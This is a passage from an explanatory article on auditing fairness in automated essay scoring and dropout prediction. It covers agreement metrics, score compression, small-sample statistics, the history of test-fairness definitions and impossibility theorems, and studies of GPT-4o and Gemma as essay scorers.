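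R² also doesn't measure the size of a gap in marks. If a system gave group A exactly the human marks and group B a hundredth of a mark less than the human marks, group would explain all of the variation in its errors, so the overall score difference would be 1. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) therefore adds the mean absolute error difference, which compares the groups' average error sizes on the marking scale.

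Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures agreement between two markers and gives large disagreements more weight:

QWK = 1 − [Σ (*j* − *k*)² × *n*_jk] / [Σ (*j* − *k*)² × *e*_jk]

Here *n*_jk is the number of essays that the human gave mark *j* and the machine gave mark *k*, and *e*_jk is the number expected if the two sets of marks were unrelated. A disagreement of two marks counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Under the 2012 framework, the value should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human markers.

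Calculating QWK for each group shows where the system agrees less well with humans, but groups with a narrow range of marks get lower values for the same errors. Suppose the squared error averages 0.25 in groups A and B, and the human and machine marks have the same average within each group. If both sets of marks have a standard deviation of 1 in group A, its QWK is 1 − 0.25/(2 × 1²) = 0.88. If the standard deviation is 0.6 in group B, its QWK is 1 − 0.25/(2 × 0.6²) = 0.65, which fails the limit. QWK also doesn't show whether a group's marks are too high or too low. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) criticize the habit of reporting QWK alone and add Loukina's three measures in their audit of French exam essays.

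### How score compression imitates bias

Score compression is a marker's tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. Training can produce it in a machine, because predicting a mark closer to the average lowers the expected squared error when the correct mark is uncertain. Suppose a machine moves every mark a fifth of the way toward 70 and has no information about which group a student belongs to. Each group below has 100 students.

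| Human mark | Machine mark | Error | Students in group A | Students in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54 | +4 | 0 | 40 |
| 60 | 62 | +2 | 10 | 30 |
| 70 | 70 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 80 | 78 | −2 | 30 | 10 |
| 90 | 86 | −4 | 40 | 0 |

Group A's average falls from 80 to 78, and group B's rises from 60 to 62. The human marks have a standard deviation of 10 in each group, so the standardized mean differences are −0.2 and +0.2, both twice the limit of 0.1. An auditor using only this measure would conclude that the machine is biased against group A.

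Students with the same human mark get the same score, whichever group they belong to. For example, every student with a human mark of 80 gets 78. The conditional score difference is therefore 0, even though the overall score difference is 0.5. The overall score accuracy measure is also 0, because the squared errors average 8 in both groups.

Loukina and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation based on real human marks, from 1 to 4, for spoken answers by speakers of six native languages. Their scorer only added random noise to the human marks, so it did not use native language. German speakers had the highest human marks, with 41% of their answers getting a 4, and their average fell from 3.35 in the human marks to 3.16 in the simulated scores. The z-score version of the standardized mean difference was −0.13 for German speakers and +0.11 for Japanese speakers, who had the lowest human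 marks. In a subsample where all six groups had the same spread of human marks, every gap was below 0.02.

Compression still lowers some students' marks. If 80 is the boundary for a top grade, 30 students in group A lose that grade, but only ten in group B do. Identifying compression as the cause affects the fix, however. Loukina and colleagues point out that developers need to make the engine more accurate at the ends of the scale, and would waste their time looking for something odd in how it handles German speakers.

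Conditioning on the human mark also has a weakness, because human marks contain random error, just like the test scores that researchers use to check teachers for bias. As a result, a machine that gave everyone exactly the mark they deserved would seem to favor the group with the higher average. Johnson and McCaffrey correct for this with errors-in-variables regression, which uses essays marked by two people to estimate the amount of random error and then removes its effect from the comparison. Only a sample of the essays needs double marking, about 5% in their data, but the correction assumes that the human markers are unbiased.

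### Bias in a single question

Test developers have long applied the same idea to individual questions. A question shows differential item functioning when people of equal ability from different groups perform differently on it. For example, a math problem about sailing could be harder for students who have never seen a boat.

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure, a common check, sorts test-takers by their total score and compares the groups within each level. Suppose that among students with 15 out of 20, the sailing problem is answered correctly by 80 of 100 in group A and 60 of 100 in group B. The odds of a correct answer are 80/20 = 4 in group A and 60/40 = 1.5 in group B, so the odds ratio is 2.7. A fair question has a ratio of about 1. The procedure combines the levels into one figure:

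odds ratio = Σ (*A right* × *B wrong* / *n*) / Σ (*A wrong* × *B right* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of students at each level. Experts then read the question and decide whether the gap comes from something irrelevant, like sailing, or from a skill that the test is meant to measure.

The procedure uses the total score as its measure of ability, so it can't detect a bias that affects every question equally. If the whole test underrates group B, the comparison matches its students with weaker students from group A, and no single question stands out. Researchers also apply the idea to the inputs of an essay scorer, such as word length or grammar errors, and call it differential feature functioning. Johnson and McCaffrey show that this method also misses bias when all the inputs favor one group to the same degree.

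### Chance, small groups and many tests

Any of these measures can show a gap by luck. For a difference between two rates, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

gap ± 1.96 × √[*p*_A(1 − *p*_A)/*n*_A + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)/*n*_B]

For false positive rates, *n* counts only the students who stayed. In the dropout example, the gap of 6.25 percentage points has an interval from about 3.5 to 9.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 students in each group instead of 1,000, the same rates would give an interval from about −2.4 to 14.9. The auditor could not then tell whether the model was slightly unfair to group A or very unfair to group B.

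ABROCA is especially easy to misread because an area cannot be negative, so random variation in the curves can only increase it. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers and Baker, 2024) simulated a model with the same true ROC curve for two groups of equal size. The true ABROCA was 0, but the median result was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 cases, even the lower end of the 95% interval was 0.03. The 0.071 from the dropout example would therefore be unremarkable in a test on 100 students.

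*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) offers a test that allows for this. The test shuffles the group labels among the students many times and recalculates ABROCA after each shuffle. The result is significant if fewer than 5% of the shuffled values exceed the real one.

Borchers then measured the test's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real gap. Researchers usually want at least 80%. With 1,000 test cases, the test reached that level only when the groups' true AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. For a difference of 0.05, even 2,000 cases were too few. Power was also low with 2,000 cases and a difference of 0.1 if the groups or the outcomes were split 90 to 10, as they often are in dropout data. Researchers typically hold back a fifth of their data for testing, so 2,000 test cases require 10,000 students. Many published findings that a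 model is fair are therefore weak evidence. Borchers suggests pooling data from several institutions.

Auditors who run many tests risk mistaking chance differences for unfairness. Five measures applied to four groups make 20 tests. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The counseling study described earlier made 756 comparisons, of which about 38 would have been significant by chance alone without a correction. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so the threshold for each of 20 tests is 0.25%. This makes real gaps harder to detect, which is a particular problem for small groups. Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing a few important comparisons before looking at the data.

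Another approach, empirical Bayes, uses results from all groups to estimate the gap for each one. The auditor first estimates how much the gaps vary across groups, then pulls each group's result toward the average, more strongly for small groups. Suppose true gaps have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one mark, and individual errors have a standard deviation of ten marks. The weight on the result for a group of *n* students is then 1 / (1 + 100/*n*). A measured gap of −5 marks shrinks to −1 in a group of 25 students, but only to −4 in a group of 400.

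*An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) combines shrinkage with loss functions, which assign a penalty to wrong conclusions, and reports that the method is more robust to small samples than traditional ones. But if a system treats one tiny group much worse than all the others, shrinkage will remove part of that real harm from the estimate as if it were noise.

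### Gaps large enough to change a grade

Statistical significance depends on the number of students as well as the size of the gap. Johnson and McCaffrey tested a simple automated scorer on three questions from a middle school reading test, with more than 16,000 answers to each. One of their statistical tests showed significant unfairness on all three questions, but the largest gap between any two ethnic groups on the first question was 0.05 points on a three-point scale. On the third it was 0.22 points on a four-point scale, between Asian students and American Indian or Alaska Native students. Johnson and McCaffrey set no general limit for such gaps, because the harm depends on the stakes of the test and on how much one question contributes to the total score.

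Counting the grades that a bias changes is a more direct way to judge its size. Suppose grade boundaries lie ten marks apart, students' marks are spread evenly between them, and the errors have a standard deviation of six marks. If a system marks one group 0.2 marks lower than another, it lowers the grades of 2% of that group, and the difference will be statistically significant with 10,000 students in each group. A difference of two marks lowers the grades of 20% of the group but will probably not be significant with 50 students in each group.

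The same arithmetic applies to the ETS limit. If marks have a standard deviation of ten, a standardized mean difference just under 0.10 is almost one mark, so a system can stay within the limit and still lower the grades of nearly one student in ten.

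## Why the fairness measures cannot all be met at once

The dropout model in the last section passed the fairness tests for false negatives, predictive parity and calibration but failed the one for false positives. Changing the model to pass that test would have made it fail at least one of the others, unless its predictions became almost perfect. Researchers in educational testing ran into the same conflict about fifty years ago, when they tried to define a fair admissions test.

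### The testing debate of the 1960s and 1970s

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination by employers and by universities that take federal money, and critics soon asked whether standardized tests broke the new law. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the definitions of fairness that followed. T. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased if the grades it predicts for a group are consistently too high or too low. She checked whether a single regression line could accurately predict college grades from SAT scores for both Black and white students at three state-supported colleges, and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

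Thorndike objected in 1971 that a fair test isn't enough if a college uses the scores unfairly. By his definition, a college must admit people from each group in proportion to the number in that group who would succeed. In this invented example, each group has 100 applicants.

| | High scorers | Of whom would succeed | Low scorers | Of whom would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
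| Group B | 20 | 16 | 80 | 16 |

A high score means an 80% chance of success in both groups and a low score means 20%, so the test satisfies Cleary. If the college admits all the high scorers, it takes 50 people from group A and 20 from group B. If everyone were admitted, 50 people in group A and 32 in group B would succeed, so Thorndike's ratio of people admitted to people who would succeed is 1 in group A and 0.63 in group B. To equalize the ratios, the college could also admit 12 low scorers from group B, but it would then be rejecting 50 people from group A who had the same chance of success as those 12.

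In 1971, Richard Darlington expressed the rival definitions in the same mathematical terms. He asked how strongly test scores may correlate with group membership before a test becomes unfair. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one. The answer depends on how strongly group and scores each correlate with later success. The last column uses assumed correlations of 0.2 between group and success and 0.5 between score and success.

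| Definition | Fair correlation between group and score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | (group–success) / (score–success) | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | (group–success) | 0.2 |
| No link between group and score among equally successful people | (group–success) × (score–success) | 0.1 |
| No link between group and score at all | 0 | 0 |

The first three definitions agree only if the test predicts success perfectly or if group and success are unrelated. Darlington's formulas also show that Cleary's definition, oddly, allows a less accurate test to differ more between groups and still count as fair. If the correlation between score and success fell to 0.25, the fair value would rise to 0.8, and below 0.2 no test could meet the definition. Thorndike's value lies between the first and the third, but Darlington warned that such a compromise "may end up satisfying nobody."

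By 1976, researchers studying test fairness had described most of today's fairness measures. Nancy Cole had proposed equal true positive rates, Linn had described predictive parity, and Petersen and Novick had considered what is now called equalized odds. Petersen and Novick rejected rules based on group parity because, they argued, such rules could legitimize the discrimination they were supposed to correct. They wanted institutions to put explicit values on the possible outcomes, including the social value of reducing disadvantage, and choose the decision with the highest expected value. Research on numerical definitions of test fairness largely stopped after that. Cole wrote in 2001 that the results of this research had been "ultimately disappointing".

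### The proofs of 2016 and 2017

The same conflict arose in a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica correctly reported in 2016 that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the program's developer, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups.

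Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that no risk score can meet three fairness conditions at once unless the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The first condition is calibration within groups. The second, balance for the positive class, requires people who have the outcome to get the same average score in each group. The third, balance for the negative class, requires the same for people who don't have it.

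The proof is short. Let *p* be the share of a group that leaves, *x* the average score of those who stay, and *y* the average score of those who leave. In a calibrated group the average score of all members equals the base rate, so

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which gives *x* = (1 − *y*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If *p* differs between the groups, the right-hand side can be the same in both only if *y* = 1. Then *x* = 0, so everyone who leaves has a score of 1 and everyone who stays has a score of 0. The earlier dropout model was calibrated but imperfect, so it could not meet both balance conditions. It violated the one for students who stayed, whose average score was 0.11 in group A and 0.26 in group B.

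Under the exception for equal base rates, a model can always meet all three conditions by giving everybody the same score, but such a score is useless. A more informative model may or may not meet them. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to a teacher who guesses each student's chance of leaving.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved the corresponding result for yes/no flags. If base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model that satisfies predictive parity cannot also have equal false positive rates (FPR) and equal false negative rates (FNR) across groups. Her proof uses an equation that links these two rates to the base rate *p* and the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are right.

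In a group of *N* students, *pN* leave, and the model flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. For every right flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 75%, for example, there is one wrong flag for every three right ones. The number of wrong flags is therefore (1 − FNR) × *pN* × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* students who stay gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

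If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but the base rate *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ unless PPV is 100%, which makes the false positive rate zero whatever the base rate. This equation therefore allows perfect prediction, and also a model that never flags anyone wrongly but misses the same share of leavers in each group.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If both groups had the same PPV and false negative rate, then by the equation the false positive rate would be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

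### A worked example

Suppose two groups have 1,000 students each, and 30% of group A and 10% of group B drop out. The rest graduate. The university uses a model to flag likely dropouts and requires that, in each group, half of the flags are right and the model misses 20% of dropouts. In group A, the model then flags 240 of the 300 dropouts and 240 of the 700 graduates. In group B, it flags 80 of the 100 dropouts and 80 of the 900 graduates. A graduate in group A is almost four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B.

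The table adds two other models that each equalize a different pair of measures.

| Held equal | Group | Right flags | Wrong flags | PPV | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | A | 240 | 240 | 50% | 34.3% | 20% |
| | B | 80 | 80 | 50% | 8.9% | 20% |
| FPR and FNR | A | 240 | 70 | 77.4% | 10% | 20% |
| | B | 80 | 90 | 47.1% | 10% | 20% |
| PPV and FPR | A | 62 | 62 | 50% | 8.9% | 79.3% |
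| | B | 80 | 80 | 50% | 8.9% | 20% |

When both error rates are equal across the groups, a flag is right 77.4% of the time in group A and 47.1% in group B. When PPV and the false positive rate are equal, the model misses 238 of group A's 300 dropouts. These are three different models, not settings of one model, and the second is much more accurate than the first in group A. None of them can equalize the remaining measure while keeping the other two equal.

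Demographic parity adds a further conflict, because the second model flags 31% of group A and 17% of group B. When both error rates are the same across groups, the gap in flag rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by (1 − FNR − FPR), which here is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The gap disappears only if the model flags dropouts and graduates equally often, which makes the flags uninformative. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, therefore recommends comparing base rates before imposing demographic parity. Removing group information from a model's inputs doesn't solve the problem either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that if base rates differ, inputs that contain no group information, either overall or among people with the same outcome, cannot predict the outcome.

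### How much room the proofs leave

The proofs do not rule out a calibrated score with equal error rates at a particular threshold, as the blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out. The second model above becomes an example if flagged students in group A get a score of 0.774 and the others get 0.087, the share of unflagged students who drop out (60 of 690). In group B, the corresponding scores are 0.471 and 0.024. These scores are calibrated, and a threshold of 0.3 produces the equal error rates in the table. Predictive parity and the balance of average scores still fail.

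Universities may also accept measures that are only roughly equal. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, but their proof does not establish how large a gap is acceptable in practice. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of PPV and error rates, in whole percentage points, that satisfy Chouldechova's equation. Allowing gaps of up to ten points instead of none raised the count from 3,640 to 199,314. When they allowed gaps of up to five points, they still found many combinations if base rates differed by less than 20 points.

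But the tolerance can hide a large relative difference. In the worked example, suppose a better model makes 225 correct and 25 wrong flags in group A, and 80 correct and 14 wrong flags in group B. PPV and both error rates now each differ by no more than five points between the groups. The false positive rate, however, is 3.6% in group A and 1.6% in group B, so a graduate in group A is more than twice as likely to get a wrong flag.

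A weak model can meet the same tolerance by flagging very few people. If it flags 45 people correctly and 37 wrongly in group A, and 20 correctly and 20 wrongly in group B, it passes on all three measures but misses at least 80% of the dropouts in each group.

Bell and colleagues also searched real datasets for lists of people that would roughly equalize all three measures. In the math section of Ukrainian school-leaving exams, the outcome they predicted had base rates of 40% for rural students and 28% for urban ones. They found suitable lists covering anywhere from 5% to 90% of students. In German, where the base rates were 27% and 9%, they found none. They also found none for boys and girls in Ukrainian, although those base rates were only about six points apart, at 10.7% and 4.3%. A gap of that size matters more when the outcome is rare, because one rate is then more than double the other.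 Splitting students by several attributes at once, such as race and sex, usually widens the gaps in base rates and makes a solution harder to find.

I would not take these results as evidence that a fair model is usually achievable. The search used the real outcomes to choose its lists, and a university does not have those outcomes when it decides whom to flag. The search showed that an acceptable list existed, but it is much harder to show that a model could have produced that list.

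Philosophers have tried replacing calibration with weaker conditions. One of these, base rate tracking, requires only that the gap between the groups' average scores equals the gap between their base rates. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that this condition still conflicts with equalised odds. In the notation above, if *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the gap in average scores is the gap in base rates times (*y* − *x*). The gaps are equal only if *y* − *x* = 1, which again means perfect prediction.

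Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *Spanning in and Spacing out?*, defend a still weaker condition that is compatible with equalized odds. This condition, "spanning", requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. But spanning requires very little, since a model that assigned random scores from 0.05 to 0.9 would satisfy both conditions in the earlier example.

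### Whether every measure is a requirement of fairness

The conflict between the measures may mean that some of them are not requirements of fairness. Brian Hedden argues for this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) with an imaginary case. Each person receives a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict as well.

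In room A, 12 people have coins labeled with a 0.75 chance of heads and eight have coins labeled 0.125. In room B, ten have coins labeled 0.6 and ten have coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels imply, ten of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the average label among people who get heads is about 0.69 in room A and 0.52 in room B, and among people who get tails it is about 0.31 in room A and 0.48 in room B.

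| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Predictive parity | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Share predicted heads | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |

Room B does worse because its coins' chances of landing heads are closer to 0.5, which makes them harder to predict. The algorithm violates all eleven measures Hedden considers except calibration. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, although violating them may still be evidence that something is wrong.

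In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply that a coin's label describes only that coin, whereas a student's dropout score is based on what happened to other students with similar records. They argue that judging people by other people's data conflicts with a right to be treated as an individual, so such predictions may have to meet extra conditions, possibly including equalized odds. This reply undermines the inference from coins to students, but it does not by itself show that equal error rates are the right protection. Hedden grants that race and gender, unlike the rooms in his example, influence the features used in a prediction.

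Calibration has critics too. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the claim, often made in its defence, that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. Hu objects that everybody belongs to many groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have a dropout score of 0.3, and 30 of each drop out. The score is calibrated by gender. But if half of each gender come from low-income families, and that half includes 25 of the 30 who drop out, the risk at that score is 50% for low-income students and 10% for the rest. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group, because an auditor can always define a group made up of the people the model got wrong.

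In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that calibration is necessary for fairness, since people do not think a lack of it in ordinary hiring amounts to unfair bias. I think Hedden's argument is still useful to auditors because it undermines treating any gap in error rates as proof of discrimination. It gives less support to clearing a model because its scores are calibrated for two or three broad groups.

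### Unequal base rates may be wrong or unjust

Both proofs assume that the true outcomes are known. If the records are wrong, an auditor can find a conflict that doesn't exist. For example, a monitoring program might perform identically for two groups of 1,000 students, flagging 80 of the 100 cheats and 90 of the 900 honest students in each. But the university might have caught all the cheats in group A and only half of those in group B, including half of the flagged cheats and half of the unflagged ones.

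| | Group A, from records | Group B, from records |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 100/1,000 = 10% | 50/1,000 = 5% |
| PPV | 80/170 = 47% | 40/170 = 24% |
| False positive rate | 90/900 = 10% | 130/950 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 20/100 = 20% | 10/50 = 20% |

An auditor with these records would conclude that the program was unfair to honest students in group B. Adjusting it to equalize the recorded error rates would then create a real difference in treatment.

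An auditor also cannot remove the problem by making the recorded base rates equal. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data in this way. The result looked fair on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they measured it with data from an audit study. In 1971, Thorndike raised the related concern that earlier discussions assumed the measure of success was relevant, reliable and unbiased.

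The harder case is a base rate that is accurate but unjust. Suppose more students in group A leave because they can't pay their rent. Even if a model predicts this correctly, a university that uses the predictions to refuse these students places adds to their disadvantage. Equal error rates don't address this kind of concern, and Ben Eidelson, in an abstract for the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020), argues that it becomes stronger as predictions become more accurate.

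One response is to treat fair procedure and distributive justice as separate problems. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, does this and argues that a single formal criterion is enough for fair procedure. Hedden similarly suggests that the best remedy for an unjust outcome may be to change social conditions, or what people do with a prediction, rather than the algorithm. For the students who can't pay their rent, that might mean a grant. This separation makes sense if the university can and will offer the grant. Otherwise, calling the algorithm fair does little for the students it excludes, and there is a stronger case for adjusting how many of them the university admits.

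### What a flag leads to

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, offer a principle that would justify the earlier rule of thumb that false negatives matter most when a flag brings help and false positives when it does harm. The principle is that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have equal prospects, whichever group they belong to. If the flag brings tutoring, need justifies giving it to one student and not another. Students who would drop out without help should therefore have the same chance of being flagged in every group, which means equal false negative rates. If the flag bars an applicant from entry, and the only good reason to refuse a place is that the applicant would fail, then applicants who would graduate should have the same chance of being flagged in every group, which means equal false positive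 rates.

The first model in the worked example wrongly flags 34.3% of future graduates in group A and 8.9% in group B. If a flag leads to an offer of tutoring, 240 students in group A receive help they don't need, which takes up tutors' time and may embarrass them. If a flag delays entry by a year, future graduates in group A lose an average of three months more than those in group B. This follows from Chouldechova's result that when everyone rated high-risk gets the same penalty, the gap between groups in the average penalty for people with the same outcome equals the penalty times the gap in error rates.

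Some combinations of measures can be met together but are acceptable for only one of these uses. Bell and colleagues imagine a high school that wants to offer tutoring to equal numbers of privileged and underprivileged students, without missing a larger share of those in need in one group than in the other. In the worked example, the university could do something similar by flagging 310 students in each group while missing 20% of dropouts in each. It would then have to flag 230 of the 900 graduates in group B, a false positive rate of 25.6%. Tutoring those 230 students might only add expense, but refusing 230 capable applicants to make the totals match would be indefensible.

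The approach that Petersen and Novick preferred starts from the cost of each error. If a needless flag costs *c* and a missed dropout costs *m*, flagging a student with a calibrated score *s* has an expected cost of (1 − *s*) × *c*, and not flagging that student costs *s* × *m*. The university should flag the student if

*s* > *c*/(*c* + *m*)

For tutoring, the university might consider missing a future dropout four times as bad as offering a needless session, which puts the threshold at 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. For entry, it might consider refusing a future graduate four times as bad as admitting someone who leaves, which puts the threshold at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. In the earlier four-score model, a threshold of 0.2 gives false positive rates of 17% in group A and 68% in group B, the same as at 0.25. A threshold of 0.8 gives 1.3% and 3.3%.

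This method makes the values explicit, but it does not equalize either error rate. The result depends entirely on who decides how serious each kind of error is, and applicants might choose very different numbers from the university's. The method also relies on calibration, because it takes each score at face value. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about a physician who applies one threshold to a clinical score.

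A developer who never considers which fairness measure to meet will usually end up close to calibration. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, prove that in many settings ordinary training produces calibrated scores, and that the closer these scores come to the best possible, the more strongly they violate equalized odds. That may be acceptable for a tutoring program, but for admission decisions someone should at least choose it deliberately.

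### Improvements without a trade-off

A poor model can fail every fairness measure at once, and the proofs don't justify leaving it uncorrected. In the earlier example of two groups with dropout rates of 30% and 10%, if group B studies at a campus that doesn't record attendance, the model performs badly there until the university adds the missing data.

| | Right flags | Wrong flags | PPV | FPR | FNR |
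|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 240 | 70 | 77.4% | 10% | 20% |
| Group B, before | 50 | 180 | 21.7% | 20% | 50% |
| Group B, after | 80 | 90 | 47.1% | 10% | 20% |

The gaps in both error rates disappear, and the gap in PPV falls from 56 points to 30. Group B gains on every measure, and nobody in group A loses anything.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, generalize this result to risk scores calibrated over the whole population. They add up the miscalibration within groups and the two imbalances in average scores, with weights for how many people each affects and how far the groups overlap. The total always equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between one group's share of the people with the outcome and its share of the people without it.

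In the four-score model, the mean squared error is 0.121. Group B makes up 67% of the students who leave and 43% of those who stay, a difference of 0.238, so total unfairness across the measures is 0.121 × 0.238 = 0.029. Because the model is calibrated in both groups, all of this comes from differences between the groups' average scores, with 0.026 from students who stay and 0.003 from those who leave. An adjustment that left the mean squared error unchanged could only move unfairness from one measure to another. Better data that halved the mean squared error would halve the total. However, gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the total, so one group of students can still be worse off after it falls.

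## Testing essay and speech scoring against human markers

Essay scoring is easier to audit than dropout prediction in one respect, because people can mark the same essays as the machine. The auditor then compares the average difference between machine and human marks across groups. If the machine scores every essay one point lower than the human markers do, that difference is the same for all groups. If it scores one group's essays 1.2 points lower on average and another's 0.9 points lower, the auditor must explain the 0.3-point gap.

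The scoring system usually receives only the essay or recording, without a name or any record of race, so a gap between groups has to come from the work itself. Spelling, length, accent or style of argument could all produce one. Comparing the system's scores with human marks is only as reliable as the human marks themselves.

### Scoring programs before LLMs

E-rater, an ETS program, scores essays from measured features of the text. The Hechinger Report describes a 2012 study in which e-rater tended to inflate the TOEFL essay scores of students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Some of these students may have memorized well-structured paragraphs. Human readers easily noticed that these essays were off-topic, but e-rater still gave them high scores. ETS says it uses e-rater alone only for practice tests and combines its scores with human marks in real exams.

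If that explanation is correct, the program was wrong to disagree with the humans, because an essay that ignores the question deserves a low mark. Other gaps are harder to interpret. A scorer from a 2021 coding competition, built on an earlier language model called BERT, gave Asian American students higher marks than humans did for written answers on a reading comprehension test, and the reason remained unclear.

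### GPT-4o and American school essays

In 2024, the ETS researchers Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang ran the same kind of test on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had just added to ChatGPT. They used 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12, on questions such as whether schools should allow cell phones. Expert raters had already scored the essays on a scale of 1 to 6. GPT-4o received the same scoring guide as the raters but no scored examples, and neither GPT-4o nor the raters had information about the students' race.

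GPT-4o's marks averaged 2.8, while the human markers' averaged 3.7. GPT-4o marked white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower than the humans did. It marked Asian American students about 1.1 points lower (3.2 against 4.3), although they still had the highest average of any group. Johnson and Zhang could not explain the extra difference. In an unpublished draft, they judged it not terribly large but too large to ignore.

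Score compression could explain much of the difference. GPT-4o gave only three 6s, while the human raters gave 732, so almost every student with a top human mark lost at least one point. An essay that humans marked 1 could not score any lower. Jill Barshay, who reported the results, also wondered whether Asian American students lost more because they were the strongest writers in the sample.

A rough check using the published averages assumes that GPT-4o's mark rises by *b* points for each extra point in the human mark, whoever wrote the essay. Asian American students' human marks averaged 0.6 points above the overall average, so GPT-4o would mark them down by (1 − *b*) × 0.6 points more than the average student. The actual difference was about 0.2 points, which makes *b* about 0.67. With that slope, an essay with a human mark of 6 would get about 4.3 from GPT-4o, and an essay with a 1 would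 get 1. Both figures are plausible because GPT-4o hardly ever awards a 6 and cannot go below 1. Compression could therefore account for the whole gap.

This explanation fits the other groups less well. A reader of The Hechinger Report calculated from its table that GPT-4o's marks were 73% of the human marks for Black and Hispanic students and 77% for white students. If both groups lost about 0.9 points, their human averages were about 3.3 and 3.9. With a slope of 0.67, white students should have lost 0.2 points more than Black and Hispanic students, but the losses were about the same.

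Rounding may hide some of the difference. Compression may also have been strongest near the top of the scale, where it would mainly affect Asian American students. But Black and Hispanic students may have lost more than compression alone would explain. In that case, the headline comparison, which singles out Asian Americans, would leave out a second gap. To find out, an auditor would compare students from different groups who had the same human mark, after correcting for random error in those marks.

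### First language and TOEFL essays

How a scorer treats Asian American pupils is a poor guide to how it treats people who learned English in Korea or Japan. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, studied how such writers are scored, using 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007. The set has 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 first languages, written in response to eight questions.

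The scorer was Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter Google model that anyone can download. Gayed had fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on 480 other TOEFL essays and their human marks. None of the eight questions appeared in that training. The model gave marks in half-point steps, almost always between 1 and 5. At least two ETS raters had marked each essay, but the public data show only whether their combined mark was low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5).

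The model did fairly well on the usual checks. It placed 77.8% of essays in the same band as the human markers, and its quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.702 was just above the ETS minimum of 0.70. Agreement was also similar across languages, at 76.5% for German speakers and 79.1% for Japanese speakers.

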